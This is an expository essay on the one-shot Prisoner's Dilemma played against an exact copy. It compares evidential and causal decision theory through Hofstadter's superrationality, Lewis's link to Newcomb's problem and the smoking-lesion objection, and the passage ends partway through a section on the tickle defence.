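# Cooperation between exact copies in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and what it implies about the self

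## The game, the copy and the two theories of choice

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later gave it its name and its story of two prisoners held in separate cells. Philosophers have since added a variant in which the other player is an exact copy of the first.

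Many people think that even a wholly selfish agent should cooperate with its copy, since the two will act alike. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter turned a similar idea into a general rule for symmetric games. But Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, report that many decision theorists think it rational to defect even against a perfect copy. Some of those who would cooperate conclude that an agent is an abstract procedure, present wherever a brain or a machine carries it out. The case therefore belongs partly to decision theory, the study of rational choice, and partly to metaphysics, the study of what exists and what makes each thing what it is.

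### The game

Each player picks one of two moves, *cooperate* or *defect*. For the prisoners, cooperating means keeping silent and defecting means testifying against the other. Here are the payoffs, in units that each player wants more of, with the agent's payoff first in each cell and the other player's second:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
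| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because of how its four payoffs are ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls them the temptation (5, for a lone defector), the reward (3, for joint cooperation), the punishment (1, for joint defection) and the sucker's payoff (0, for a lone cooperator). Any game with the same symmetry and ranking has the same structure. The ranking is enough for some purposes, but both theories of choice below require averaging the payoffs, so their sizes matter too. The numbers here therefore measure how much each outcome is worth to the player, and a rise from 1 to 3 is worth twice as much as a rise from 0 to 1.

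If the other player cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting brings more either way, so decision theorists say that it *dominates* cooperating. The other player can reason the same way, so two players who follow dominance get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

The game is also *one-shot*, meaning the players meet once and have no dealings afterwards. In a repeated game, a player can have reason to cooperate because the other may respond to a defection by defecting in a later round. A one-shot game rules out this reason, along with reputation and gratitude.

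Dominance reasoning can lead to bad decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in either case, and that he had therefore better not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the general rule that the states of the world in the table must be independent of the agent's acts. Passing is not independent of studying, so the student may not argue from dominance.

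An argument from dominance requires the players' moves to be independent. Against a stranger, the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition easily enough. Against a copy, it is less clear what the condition means, because "independent" can mean either that neither move affects the other or that neither is evidence of the other. Copies' moves are independent only in the first sense, since each is very good evidence of what the other will be. Much of the disagreement about copies is over which kind of independence the argument requires.

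### The exact copy

The *copy case* is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. Neither can affect the other's choice, and each cares only about its own payoff. An *exact copy* is a second agent that matches the first in every respect relevant to its choice and receives the same information, including the payoffs and the fact that the other player is a copy.

Joe Carlsmith gives a clean version in *Can you control the past?*. The agent is a deterministic computer program that wants money for itself and does not care about copies of itself. The authorities copy it perfectly, place the copy far away and show both programs exactly the same scene. Each must either send the other a million dollars (cooperate) or take a thousand for itself (defect). If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and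 the other gets nothing. The sums are larger than those in the table, but the outcomes rank in the same order.

The definition requires the players to match in whatever goes into the choice, such as beliefs, wants and habits of reasoning. Other similarities are not enough. Identical twins, for example, share their genes but still often choose differently. The players need not match in things that play no part in the choice. Carlsmith imagines giving one player a blue hat and the other a red one, or letting small errors creep into the copying. The two might then write different words on their whiteboards, but he thinks it very plausible that their choices of button would still be correlated.

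Two agents who start out identical could choose differently if they receive different information. For example, a light might come on in only one room to show that the copy has already chosen. Carlsmith points out that some people change their reasoning when they see such a light. They think the other choice has already been made, so they may as well defect. An agent that learned its copy had cooperated could even defect without contradiction, as long as the copy had not received the same news. Giving both players the same information rules out both possibilities.

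If pressing the agent's button sent a signal that moved the copy's hand, everyone would agree that cooperating gets the agent 3 instead of 1. Carlsmith rules out this kind of causal contact by placing the two so far apart that even a message travelling at the speed of light would arrive after the copy had chosen. Neither choice can therefore influence the other, whatever else links them.

Self-interest is the easiest condition to forget, because people naturally feel some warmth towards their own copy. Suppose the agent gave the copy's payoff the same weight as its own. If the copy cooperated, cooperating would be worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting 5 + 0 = 5. If the copy defected, cooperating would be worth 0 + 5 = 5 and defecting 1 + 1 = 2. Cooperating would then dominate, and there would be no dilemma. So the copies must be selfish for the dilemma to arise. They have exactly the same character,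 yet they want different things, since each wants the units to come to *itself*. Carlsmith calls such agents "indexically selfish", after words like "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them.

The definition does not guarantee that the players make the same move. If they choose partly by chance, two exact copies have the same probability of cooperating but may still act differently. If each cooperates independently with probability *p*, their moves match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 82% when *p* is 0.9 and 50% when *p* is 0.5. Present-day language models also choose partly by chance. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a report on training experiments with the language model Kimi K2.6, describes two copies of a model with the same prompt and the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as having effectively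 the same probability of cooperating, but not necessarily making the same move.

A copy in this position can still learn about the other's move from its own, though less directly. If it cooperates, that is some evidence that copies like it usually cooperate, and so that the other will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the second but does not cause it. A copy that already knew *p*, its exact probability of cooperating, would learn nothing more about the other copy from its own move.

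A deterministic program avoids these problems. The same code with the same input gives the same output every time, unless the machine malfunctions. A copy of a person would have to match the original in a great many physical details, and a stray disturbance in the brain might still make the two diverge. Carlsmith notes that a program doesn't have to be duplicated atom by atom, and physics itself doesn't have to be deterministic, as long as the program runs inside a deterministic simulation. Soares and Fallenstein likewise use two identical deterministic agents, each of which knows that the other is identical. The copies from here on are deterministic unless the text mentions chance.

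### Evidential and causal decision theory

Most decision theorists tell an agent facing uncertainty to compare *expected payoffs*. The expected payoff of an act is the average of the payoffs it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. The two main theories of choice disagree about which probabilities to use.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses the probability of each state of the world given that the agent performs the act. For an act *A*, possible states *S* and payoffs *u*, the formula is:

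EDT value of *A* = Σ P(*S* | *A*) × *u*(*A*, *S*)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the states", and P(*S* | *A*) is the conditional probability of *S* given *A*, which is P(*S* and *A*) divided by P(*A*). For example, if students who sit in the front row pass more often, a student has an evidential reason to sit there, provided that her choice of seat gives her new information about her chances of passing.

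*Causal decision theory* (CDT) uses the probability of what the act would bring about:

CDT value of *A* = Σ P(*A* → *S*) × *u*(*A*, *S*)

Here *A* → *S* stands for the conditional "if the agent did *A*, then *S* would be the case". Robert Stalnaker proposed this formula in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. Where the act has no influence on a state, P(*A* → *S*) equals P(*S*) whatever the agent does. So if keen students merely prefer the front, the student in the lecture hall has no causal reason to move forward, because sitting there would not help her to pass. Causal decision theory has other formulations, including David Lewis's, which includes the causal facts in the states themselves, but they all agree about cases like these.

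In the copy case the two formulas pull apart. Given that the agent cooperates, its deterministic copy certainly cooperates, so the EDT value of cooperating is 3. Given that it defects, the copy certainly defects, so the EDT value of defecting is 1. For the causal calculation, let *p* be the probability, in the agent's opinion, that the copy cooperates. Nothing the agent does will alter what the copy does, so *p* stays the same in both sums:

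- Cooperating: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- Defecting: 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1

Defecting beats cooperating by *p* + 1, which is positive for every possible *p*. A follower of CDT therefore defects however likely the copy is to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cooperating as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does not help cause one.

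EDT can recommend cooperating even when the match is imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent that makes the same move as the agent 90% of the time. With the payoffs in the table, the EDT value of cooperating with that opponent is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, against 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 for defecting.

The two theories first came into open conflict over another puzzle, *Newcomb's problem*, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both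 yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, so CDT favours taking both. But people who take only the opaque box almost always find the million in it, so EDT favours taking only that box. Philosophers remain divided. In a 2009 survey cited by Carlsmith, 31% would take both boxes, 21% would take one and 47% gave some other answer. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% would take both and 31.2% would take one.

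Newcomb's problem and the copy case are closely related. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) observed that the best way to predict whether someone will take the thousand is to make a replica of them, put it in a replica of their situation and see what it does. A copy in the next room can therefore serve as the predictor. Carlsmith's version of the copy case even uses the same four sums as Newcomb's problem.

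### Two views of the agent

So far "the agent" has meant one of two players, which is how most people would describe the scene. This fits what may be called the *physical view of the agent*, in which the agent who decides is one particular physical system, such as a body or a computer, and a copy is another agent. Causal decision theory usually goes with this view. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* describes an agent that imagines the universe as it will be at the moment of acting, changes only its own physical act while leaving everything else at that moment the same, including the copy's act, and works out what follows.

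On the *algorithmic view of the agent*, the decision-maker is an abstract algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that turns information into a choice. Every system that runs the algorithm is an instance of that one agent, somewhat as every performance of a piece of music is an instance of the same piece. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* gave an early version of this view by representing the decision-maker as a computational process. In the later functional decision theory (FDT), the agent also chooses as though it were fixing the output of its algorithm everywhere it runs. Writers on internet forums call this view the "algorithmic ontology", an ontology being an account of what exists.

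The agent's view of what it is affects what it thinks it is deciding. If it is one machine, it decides one move and has to form an opinion about the other, but if it is the algorithm that both machines run, it decides both. The moves then can't differ, so the agent is choosing between a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperation looks sensible, and the agent doesn't need to treat its own act as a sign of someone else's. This could make the algorithmic view attractive to someone who feels sure about cooperating.

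The judgement that you should cooperate with your copy fits the view that you are an algorithm, but it may not be a reason to believe that view. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, asked for a clear argument for the view in a thread on *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, his page of brief posts on LessWrong, an online forum where many people hold it. He added that he shares the intuition about copies but does not count it as such an argument.

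## Superrationality and the argument from symmetry

One argument for cooperating does not depend on any view of what an agent is. It needs only players who are in the same position and who reason equally well:

1. The players are in the same position, with the same moves, payoffs and information.
2. Each decides by reasoning alone, and reasoning gives a single answer to a given problem.
3. So every player reaches the same answer.
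4. So only two outcomes are possible: everyone cooperates or everyone defects.
5. Each player gets 3 if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects.
6. So the answer that reasoning gives is to cooperate.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces this *symmetry argument* to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Rapoport put it forward in 1966 but did not press it, and later preferred a different solution to the dilemma. The philosopher Lawrence Davis took it up in 1977. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Davis claimed only that cooperating is rational "under certain conditions". Hofstadter published the best-known version in his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, which he reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He called players who reason this way *superrational*.

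### Twenty friends

For the column, Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and offered them a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma for real money, which the magazine would pay. Each friend had to answer with a single C or D, which would be their move against each of the other nineteen, with the payoffs from the table above in dollars. If everyone cooperated, each would get 19 × 3 = $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95. He asked them not to consult anyone and to aim only to win as much money as they could for themselves, and he told them they were all about equally bright.

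Hofstadter expected most of the twenty players to cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector got 6 × 5 + 13 × 1 = $43, and each cooperator got 5 × 3 = $15. Everyone did worse than the $57 each would have got if all twenty had cooperated. But any one of the six cooperators would have got $39 by defecting if the others' choices had stayed the same.

Most of the defectors whose reasons Hofstadter reports relied on dominance or independence. David Policansky saw two buttons, one of which always paid more. Sidney Nagel lost sleep looking for a reason to cooperate, but concluded that his choice would not affect what anyone else chose. Martin Gardner defected with a sigh and compared his predicament to Newcomb's problem, as Lewis had done in 1979. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperative strategies do in the repeated game, saw no reason to cooperate in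 a single round.

Scott Buresh came closest to the symmetry argument. He assumed that everyone thought as he did, and since he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, he expected six or seven cooperators. He then worked out what each move would earn with that many cooperators, and defected. He had used himself as a sample of the group, but he calculated the payoffs as if his own move were separate from it.

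At least three of the six cooperators did not cooperate for the reason Hofstadter wanted. Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan flipped a coin.

These results don't refute the symmetry argument, which applies to people who decide by reasoning alone and know this about one another. Hofstadter later wished his letter had stated these conditions. But the results do suggest that the argument seldom applies to real groups, since twenty bright people given the same problem did not converge on one answer. Exact copies avoid this difficulty if they are deterministic, because they then make the same choice even if they reason badly or the problem has no single rational answer. For them, step 4 needs no further argument, and only the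 inference from it to cooperation remains in doubt.

### The division sum and the sealed envelopes

Hofstadter uses a division problem to argue that the symmetry argument doesn't require one person's choice to influence the others', as many readers suspect it does. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California both divide 507 by 13. Both get 39 because arithmetic is the same in both places, although neither influences the other. If the girl first guesses 49, she can conclude that if 49 is right, the boy will write 49 too, without believing that she has any power over his answer.

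He then supposes that the other players have already answered, and that their answers lie on the table in opaque envelopes. It is tempting to think that the answers are now fixed and that one may as well defect. Hofstadter asks the reader to imagine that the envelopes hold answers to the division sum instead. You are about to seal your own answer of 49 when you check it and change it to 39. The other answers don't change when you do this. What changes is your belief about them, because you now expect them to say 39. In the same way, a player who reasons her way from defecting to cooperating should revise her opinion of what the envelopes contain. (This holds only while the envelopes stay sealed.)

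This explains how the answers can match without either player influencing the other. It doesn't yet explain why a player should care about the match when she decides what to do, so Nagel could accept everything about the envelopes and still defect.

A group is superrational only if each member is rational, relies on the others to be rational, relies on them to rely on everyone else, and so on without end. Hofstadter defines superrational thinkers recursively, as thinkers who take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers. Much of this is standard. Game theorists usually assume that each player is rational, knows that the other is, knows that the other knows it, and so on, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, yet they conclude that both players will defect. Superrational players reason in a different order, first taking it as given that everyone will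 answer alike and only then comparing the payoffs.

### Dice and doubt

Players may also leave the choice to chance. Hofstadter considers two players who each cooperate with the same probability *p*, but who roll separate dice. Both cooperate with probability *p*², which pays each of them 3. Both defect with probability (1 − *p*)², which pays 1. A given player defects alone with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which pays 5, and cooperates alone with that same probability, which pays nothing. The expected payoff for each player is therefore:

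3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − *p*²

This equals 1 when *p* is 0, 2.25 when *p* is one half, and 3 when *p* is 1. Its slope, 3 − 2*p*, is positive for every *p* from 0 to 1, so the players do best by cooperating with certainty.

The result depends on the size of the payoffs. Suppose a lone defector got 10 instead of 5. The game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the expected payoff would be 1 + 8*p* − 6*p*², which is highest when *p* is two thirds. Superrational players would then defect a third of the time and expect about 3.67 each, more than they would get by always cooperating.

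Superrational players who follow the same rule can still act differently. Hofstadter illustrated this with another game. Twenty people each learn that they will win a billion dollars if they send a telegram and nobody else does. Nobody wins if they all send one or if none of them does. Their best common rule is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send the telegram only if a chosen number comes up. This gives about a 38% chance that exactly one telegram arrives, and each player has a little under a 2% chance of the prize.

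Trust within a group can also break down. Hofstadter describes a game, suggested by his friend Bob Wolf, in which twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back looks obviously right until a player wonders whether one of the others might waver. She then realises that her own wavering is a sign that they are all wavering, which gives her more reason to push. Hofstadter calls this *reverberant doubt*. Even a small doubt can make pushing the better choice. If each of the other nineteen has a 12% chance of pushing, the chance that none of them does is about 9%, so holding back is worth about $88 on average, while pushing is worth $100.

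This kind of doubt depends on the possibility that the players will act differently. Deterministic copies can rule that out, so neither has reason to fear being the only one to cooperate.

### The "fallacy of the twins"

The economist Ken Binmore calls the symmetry argument the "fallacy of the twins". He objects to the move from step 4 to step 6. Two rational players will act alike, but they also act alike if they both defect, so symmetry alone does not favour cooperating. Nor does it take away a player's option of acting differently from the other. The two outcomes in which only one player defects lie off the diagonal of the payoff table. A player can be sure that neither will occur and still need them to work out what each of her moves would get her. Binmore does defend, in *Why do people cooperate?*, Thomas Hobbes's view that people can have rational grounds to cooperate without being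 nice to each other.

Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, makes a similar point with two prisoners, Andrea and Bryan, who will each serve one year if both stay silent. Andrea accepts the symmetry argument and decides to stay silent, confident that Bryan will do the same. But she then sees that she could avoid her year in prison by confessing. Collins thinks a decision is rational only if the person who has made it sees no better alternative. Unlike staying silent, confessing meets this condition, because Andrea would only lengthen her sentence by switching to silence while Bryan confessed.

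Hofstadter answers Andrea with an analogy. Two friends have identical taste in music, and there are two concerts on the same evening. Each would like the other to go to the concert she misses, because the other hears music just as she does and could tell her what it was like. But because their tastes are identical, they will both choose the same concert. Similarly, Andrea wants to confess because she expects Bryan to stay silent, and she expects this only because he reasons as she does. If her reasoning now leads her to confess, she should expect his to lead him to confess too, so she can no longer expect to go free.

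The argument from symmetry is a good reply to someone who defects in the hope of exploiting the other player, but it doesn't answer someone who defects because defection is dominant. Andrea's reason to confess doesn't depend on believing that Bryan will stay silent. If she expects him to confess, staying silent would get her ten years instead of five.

Both sides can agree that the two players will act alike, but they disagree about how to compare the options. The defender of symmetry compares the two outcomes that might occur, joint cooperation and joint defection. The critic holds one player's move fixed and compares the payoffs of the other player's possible moves. Step 4 describes what will happen, and a rule of choice is needed to conclude from it what a player should do. Superrationality is such a rule, so the symmetry argument cannot justify it.

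A weaker version of the argument doesn't assume that the two decisions are certain to match. Let *m* be the probability that they do. With Collins's prison sentences, silence gives the shorter expected sentence when *m* is above 5/7, or about 71%, and the payoffs in the table above happen to give the same threshold. Collins rejects this version too, arguing that it treats one prisoner's decision as conditional on the other's when the two are separate events. But they are only causally separate, so he still needs a reason to ignore the evidence that one decision gives about the other.

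Hofstadter's own account of choice makes his conclusion harder to reach. He points out that schoolchildren work out what 507 divided by 13 is rather than choosing it, and he thinks his letter likewise called for reasoning and left no room for choice. If so, the answer is already fixed, and a player cannot make it "cooperate" by noticing that everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated. Suppose a teacher promised every child $57 if they all wrote 49 and $19 if they all wrote 39. The correct answer would still be 39. In the same way, if the dominance argument is sound, superrational players will all discover that it is, defect, and collect $19 each. Hofstadter says that the more convinced a player is of her answer, the more certain she should be that others share it, whichever answer she reaches.

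Taken strictly, this makes cooperating a way to learn good news. Howard mentions a similar example from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, in which a Calvinist abstains from sin in order to have been saved. If God has already decided who is saved, the Calvinist may learn from his good conduct that he is among them, but his conduct cannot change God's decision.

A defender can say that practical reasoning differs from arithmetic. An act is the right answer because it serves the player's aims, so the payoffs help determine which answer is right, whereas the teacher's prizes do not affect the sum. This seems correct, but it does not settle which payoffs a player should compare, which was the point in dispute.

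### Two formal versions

Game theorists have tried to state exactly what superrational players must believe. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, work with the same payoffs as the table above. They call an action *a*\* "superrationally justifiable" if no other action would pay any player more when everyone takes it:

*u*(*a*\*, …, *a*\*) ≥ *u*(*a*, …, *a*) for every action *a*

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only cooperating is justifiable, since each player gets 3 if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects. Game theorists call what a player believes about the others her *type*, a technical use unrelated to the distinction between types and tokens. A player of superrational type is certain that all the others share her type and that they will all take the same justifiable action.

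Such a player will still defect if she simply wants the larger payoff. Tohmé and Viglizzo therefore add a rule that a player of superrational type takes the action she expects the others to take. If only one action is justifiable, this rule lets them prove that everyone cooperates. The proof takes one sentence because the rule already supplies the step that Binmore said was missing. Someone who doubts that matching the other player is rational will doubt the rule for the same reason.

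In one example, players do badly by matching. Two players get 1 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Superrational players who do not randomise always get nothing. If each flips a fair coin, they can expect one half each, which is less than the 1 each that two ordinary players would get by settling on different actions.

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, reaches joint cooperation without using symmetry. He assumes that both players are rational and predict each other correctly, and that this would still have been true if either had acted differently. He then eliminates outcomes in two rounds. With the payoffs used here, a player who defects is sure of at least 1, so a rational player who foresaw getting 0 by cooperating would not cooperate. The first round therefore rules out both outcomes in which only one player defects.

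The second round rules out joint defection. Suppose a player foresees this outcome and expects to get 1. If he had cooperated, then by assumption he would still have been rational and foreseen the result. The first round showed that he could not then have got 0, so both players would have cooperated and he would have got 3. It was therefore not rational for him to defect.

The method also gives answers in some games where the players' positions differ, though in others it eliminates every outcome. The argument depends on what would have happened if a player had acted otherwise. Most game theorists suppose that the other player's move would have been the same. Fourny supposes that the prediction would still have been correct, so if one player had chosen differently, the other would have predicted differently. He argues that the lack of any causal link between the players does not show which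 supposition is right. A causal decision theorist will say that it shows the first is right, at least for two people in separate rooms.

Tohmé and Viglizzo describe superrational players as people who "identify with each other". In their model, this means that the players' beliefs match and that they take the same action, not that they merge into one agent. Hofstadter told his twenty friends to count only their own winnings, and a husband and wife among them made opposite moves. The symmetry argument relies on such people recognising that they reason alike. It gives them no more reason to think they are one self than the two schoolchildren have when they both write 39.

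## The copy's choice as evidence

The symmetry argument shows that two copies will act alike, but deriving a recommendation from it requires a rule of choice. Evidential decision theory provides one, since it lets an agent treat her own move as evidence of the other player's. She can do this while believing that she is one physical system and her copy is someone else in another room.

### How good the evidence has to be

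Let *q* be the probability that the other player makes the same move as the agent, given either of her moves. If she cooperates, she gets 3 with probability *q* and nothing otherwise. If she defects, she gets 1 with probability *q* and 5 otherwise. The EDT values are therefore:

- Cooperating: 3*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 3*q*
- Defecting: 1*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*

Cooperating has the higher value when *q* exceeds 5/7 (about 71%), the same threshold as with Collins's prison sentences. For an exact copy, *q* is 1, and the values are again 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. When *q* is one half, the agent's move gives her no evidence about the other player's, and defecting has the higher value, 3 against 1.5.

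The threshold depends on the payoffs. Write *T* for the temptation, *R* for the reward, *P* for the punishment and *S* for the sucker's payoff. The same working then gives, for any Prisoner's Dilemma:

*q* > (*T* − *S*) / [(*T* − *S*) + (*R* − *P*)]

The more the players gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, the weaker the evidence can be and still favor cooperating. With the payoffs in Carlsmith's version, the threshold is only a 50.05% chance that the copy makes the same choice.

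The probability *q* is a degree of belief and need not show up in statistics. Oesterheld points out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that if two similar agents made the same decision over and over, the record would show no correlation, because neither ever varied. Someone who saw one of them cooperate would still become more confident that the other had too.

Small differences between the players, such as Carlsmith's coloured hats, need not lower *q* by much, but differences in their reasons matter more. Oesterheld notes that someone who cooperates because of the evidential argument learns little about how people who dismiss that argument will behave. He also doubts that ordinary people's decisions are often linked closely enough for the argument to apply, even when a letter tells them they think alike.

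### From the predictor to the fellow prisoner

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, explains how a prisoner can do the work of Newcomb's predictor. He describes the agent in Newcomb's problem by three conditions:

1. She may take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. She may also get a million, but nothing she does now has any effect on whether she gets it.
3. She gets the million if and only if the predictor forecasts that she will leave the thousand.

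In Lewis's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating means leaving the thousand. The first two conditions also hold for each prisoner. Under the third, a prisoner instead gets the million if and only if the *other prisoner* leaves his thousand.

Lewis removes this difference in stages. He first argues that the forecast need not come before the choice, provided that the agent cannot affect it. He then argues that nobody has to make a forecast at all. A computer could run a process whose result would justify a forecast, then trigger a machine that pays out the million. The problem requires only a process that *could* serve to predict the agent's choice, and a million that depends on the result.

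The obvious process of this kind is simulation. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate of the agent, but Lewis also allows a working scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer, marks on paper or beads on an abacus. Even beads can replicate her choice if their arrangement corresponds, in some complicated way, to whatever goes into it. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the fellow prisoner. If he serves as the replica, the third condition for Newcomb's problem becomes the third condition for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

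Most fellow prisoners are poor replicas, so Lewis also works out how reliable a replica must be for EDT to recommend leaving the thousand. Count the million as 1 and the thousand as *r*. Let *A* be the probability that the replica does the same as the agent given that she takes the thousand, and *B* the probability that it does the same given that she leaves it. If she takes the thousand, she gets *r* for certain and the million only if the replica fails to match her, which is worth *r* + (1 − *A*). If she leaves it, she gets the million only if the replica matches her, which is worth *B*. Leaving the thousand is better when *A* + *B* is more than 1 + *r*, so the average of *A* and *B* has to exceed:

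(1 + *r*) / 2

If value is proportional to money, *r* is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005, so a replica only slightly more reliable than a coin toss is enough. The threshold is a little higher if each extra dollar matters less to a person who already has many.

Lewis meant this result to answer people who thought Newcomb's problem was too fanciful to teach anything. Prisoner's Dilemmas are common in real life, and because the threshold is so low, the two theories of choice could disagree about many of them. Lewis set out EDT's case for cooperation but rejected it. He would take the thousand even if he were certain that both prisoners would choose alike, because the other prisoner's choice does not depend on his.

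### Whether the two problems are one

Several philosophers have denied that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem, including Woodward (2006) in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*. Jordan Howard Sobel's 1985 objection bears directly on how to use EDT. Sobel accepted that psychological twins face a Newcomb problem, but pointed out that a prisoner may be nearly certain that both will make the same move without treating her own move as evidence of the other's.

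Suppose a prisoner is 99% sure that she will defect and, for unrelated reasons, 99% sure that the other prisoner will too. The probability that their moves match is 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98%, which is far above 5/7. But if she did cooperate, she would still think it 99% likely that he had defected. With the payoffs in the table, her expected payoff is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 from cooperating and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04 from defecting, so EDT recommends defecting. The *q* in the calculation must therefore be the probability of a match *given each move*, not the overall probability of a match.

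Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, defends Lewis by saying that a good replica reasons as the agent does. Sobel's two prisoners merely happen to be likely to make the same move, so they are not good replicas of each other, and Lewis never claimed that their situation was like facing a highly reliable predictor.

José Luis Bermúdez raised a deeper objection in 2013. He argued that a prisoner faces Newcomb's problem only if she is confident that the other prisoner is similar enough to serve as a simulation of her. But then she can no longer take seriously the two outcomes in which only one of them defects. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the players must regard all four outcomes as real possibilities, so she is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If Bermúdez is right, neither is someone playing against an exact copy, since a copy rules out those two outcomes more firmly than any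 other opponent could.

Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, calls this argument unsound. Badici replies that Lewis does not require much similarity. The million only has to depend on some process that could be used to predict the agent's choice, and even a poor replica provides one. At a reliability of 51%, all four outcomes remain live and the two theories of choice still disagree. This answers Bermúdez's claim that no Prisoner's Dilemma can be a Newcomb problem, but it doesn't help with exact copies, for whom only two outcomes are live. In their case, the disagreement is partly about what to call a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia defines the game by the ranking of its payoffs, and under that definition copies can play it. Someone who reserves the name for games with four live outcomes can call the copy case something else, but the EDT values will still be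 3 and 1.

In later papers Bermúdez added that a prisoner faces another player with aims, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem only responds to the agent and has no stake in the outcome. Badici answers that the predictor prefers to be right. This is not very convincing, because Lewis had already replaced the predictor with beads on an abacus, which have no preferences. But the other player's aims matter to an agent who follows EDT only as evidence of his move. If her own move is already better evidence, it makes no difference to her whether he has any aims.

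### The smoking lesion

EDT seems to go wrong in some other cases where an act is evidence of something it does not cause. In the best-known case, a lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Susan enjoys smoking and knows all this. Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion, and that 80% of people with the lesion and 5% of people without it get lung cancer. A smoker's chance of cancer is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5% = 72.5%, and a non-smoker's is 12.5%. If Susan uses these figures, then under EDT she should not smoke. But giving up would not remove the lesion, and most philosophers think she should smoke.

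This is awkward for anyone who cooperates on evidential grounds. If it is foolish for Susan to abstain on the grounds that abstaining would be a good sign, it may be equally foolish to cooperate for the same reason.

The usual reply is the *tickle defence*. The lesion has to make people smoke somehow, and presumably it does so by making them want to. Susan can tell whether she has this desire, which is the "tickle" of the name. Once she knows that she has it, she already has whatever bad news it carries about the lesion. Lighting the cigarette adds nothing:

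P(lesion | desire and smoking) = P(lesion | desire and not smoking)

The desire *screens off* the lesion from the act. Her chance of cancer is now the same whether or not she smokes, so smoking is permissible under EDT.

Oesterheld gives a similar explanation for a case of Yudkowsky's, in which a gene causes both throat abscesses and a habit of chewing gum, while chewing gum protects against abscesses. The gene presumably gave people a taste for gum long before anyone published a study of it. Someone who reads the study, applies EDT and decides not to chew has therefore learned little about her genes, because her reasoning already explains her decision, just as wet grass is no sign of rain if you know the sprinkler has been on.

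Oesterheld also replies that these medical cases involve a different kind of correlation. A gene or a lesion is a common cause of the act and the illness, whereas the link between two copies is closer to a logical one, since all instances of a decision procedure must give the same output. Some decision theories treat the two kinds of link differently. But EDT's formula contains only the probability of each state given each act, regardless of where those probabilities come from. A follower of EDT who wants to both smoke and cooperate has to show that the tickle removes the evidence in Susan's case but not in the copy's.

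### Whether a copy can feel the tickle

Some defenders of EDT believed that the tickle removes the evidence in both cases. Ellery Eells argued that any common cause of a rational person's act must work through her beliefs and desires. According to Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Eells called a fact about the agent's own beliefs and desires a *metatickle* and thought that a sophisticated agent would always have one available. If so, EDT agrees with CDT that the agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

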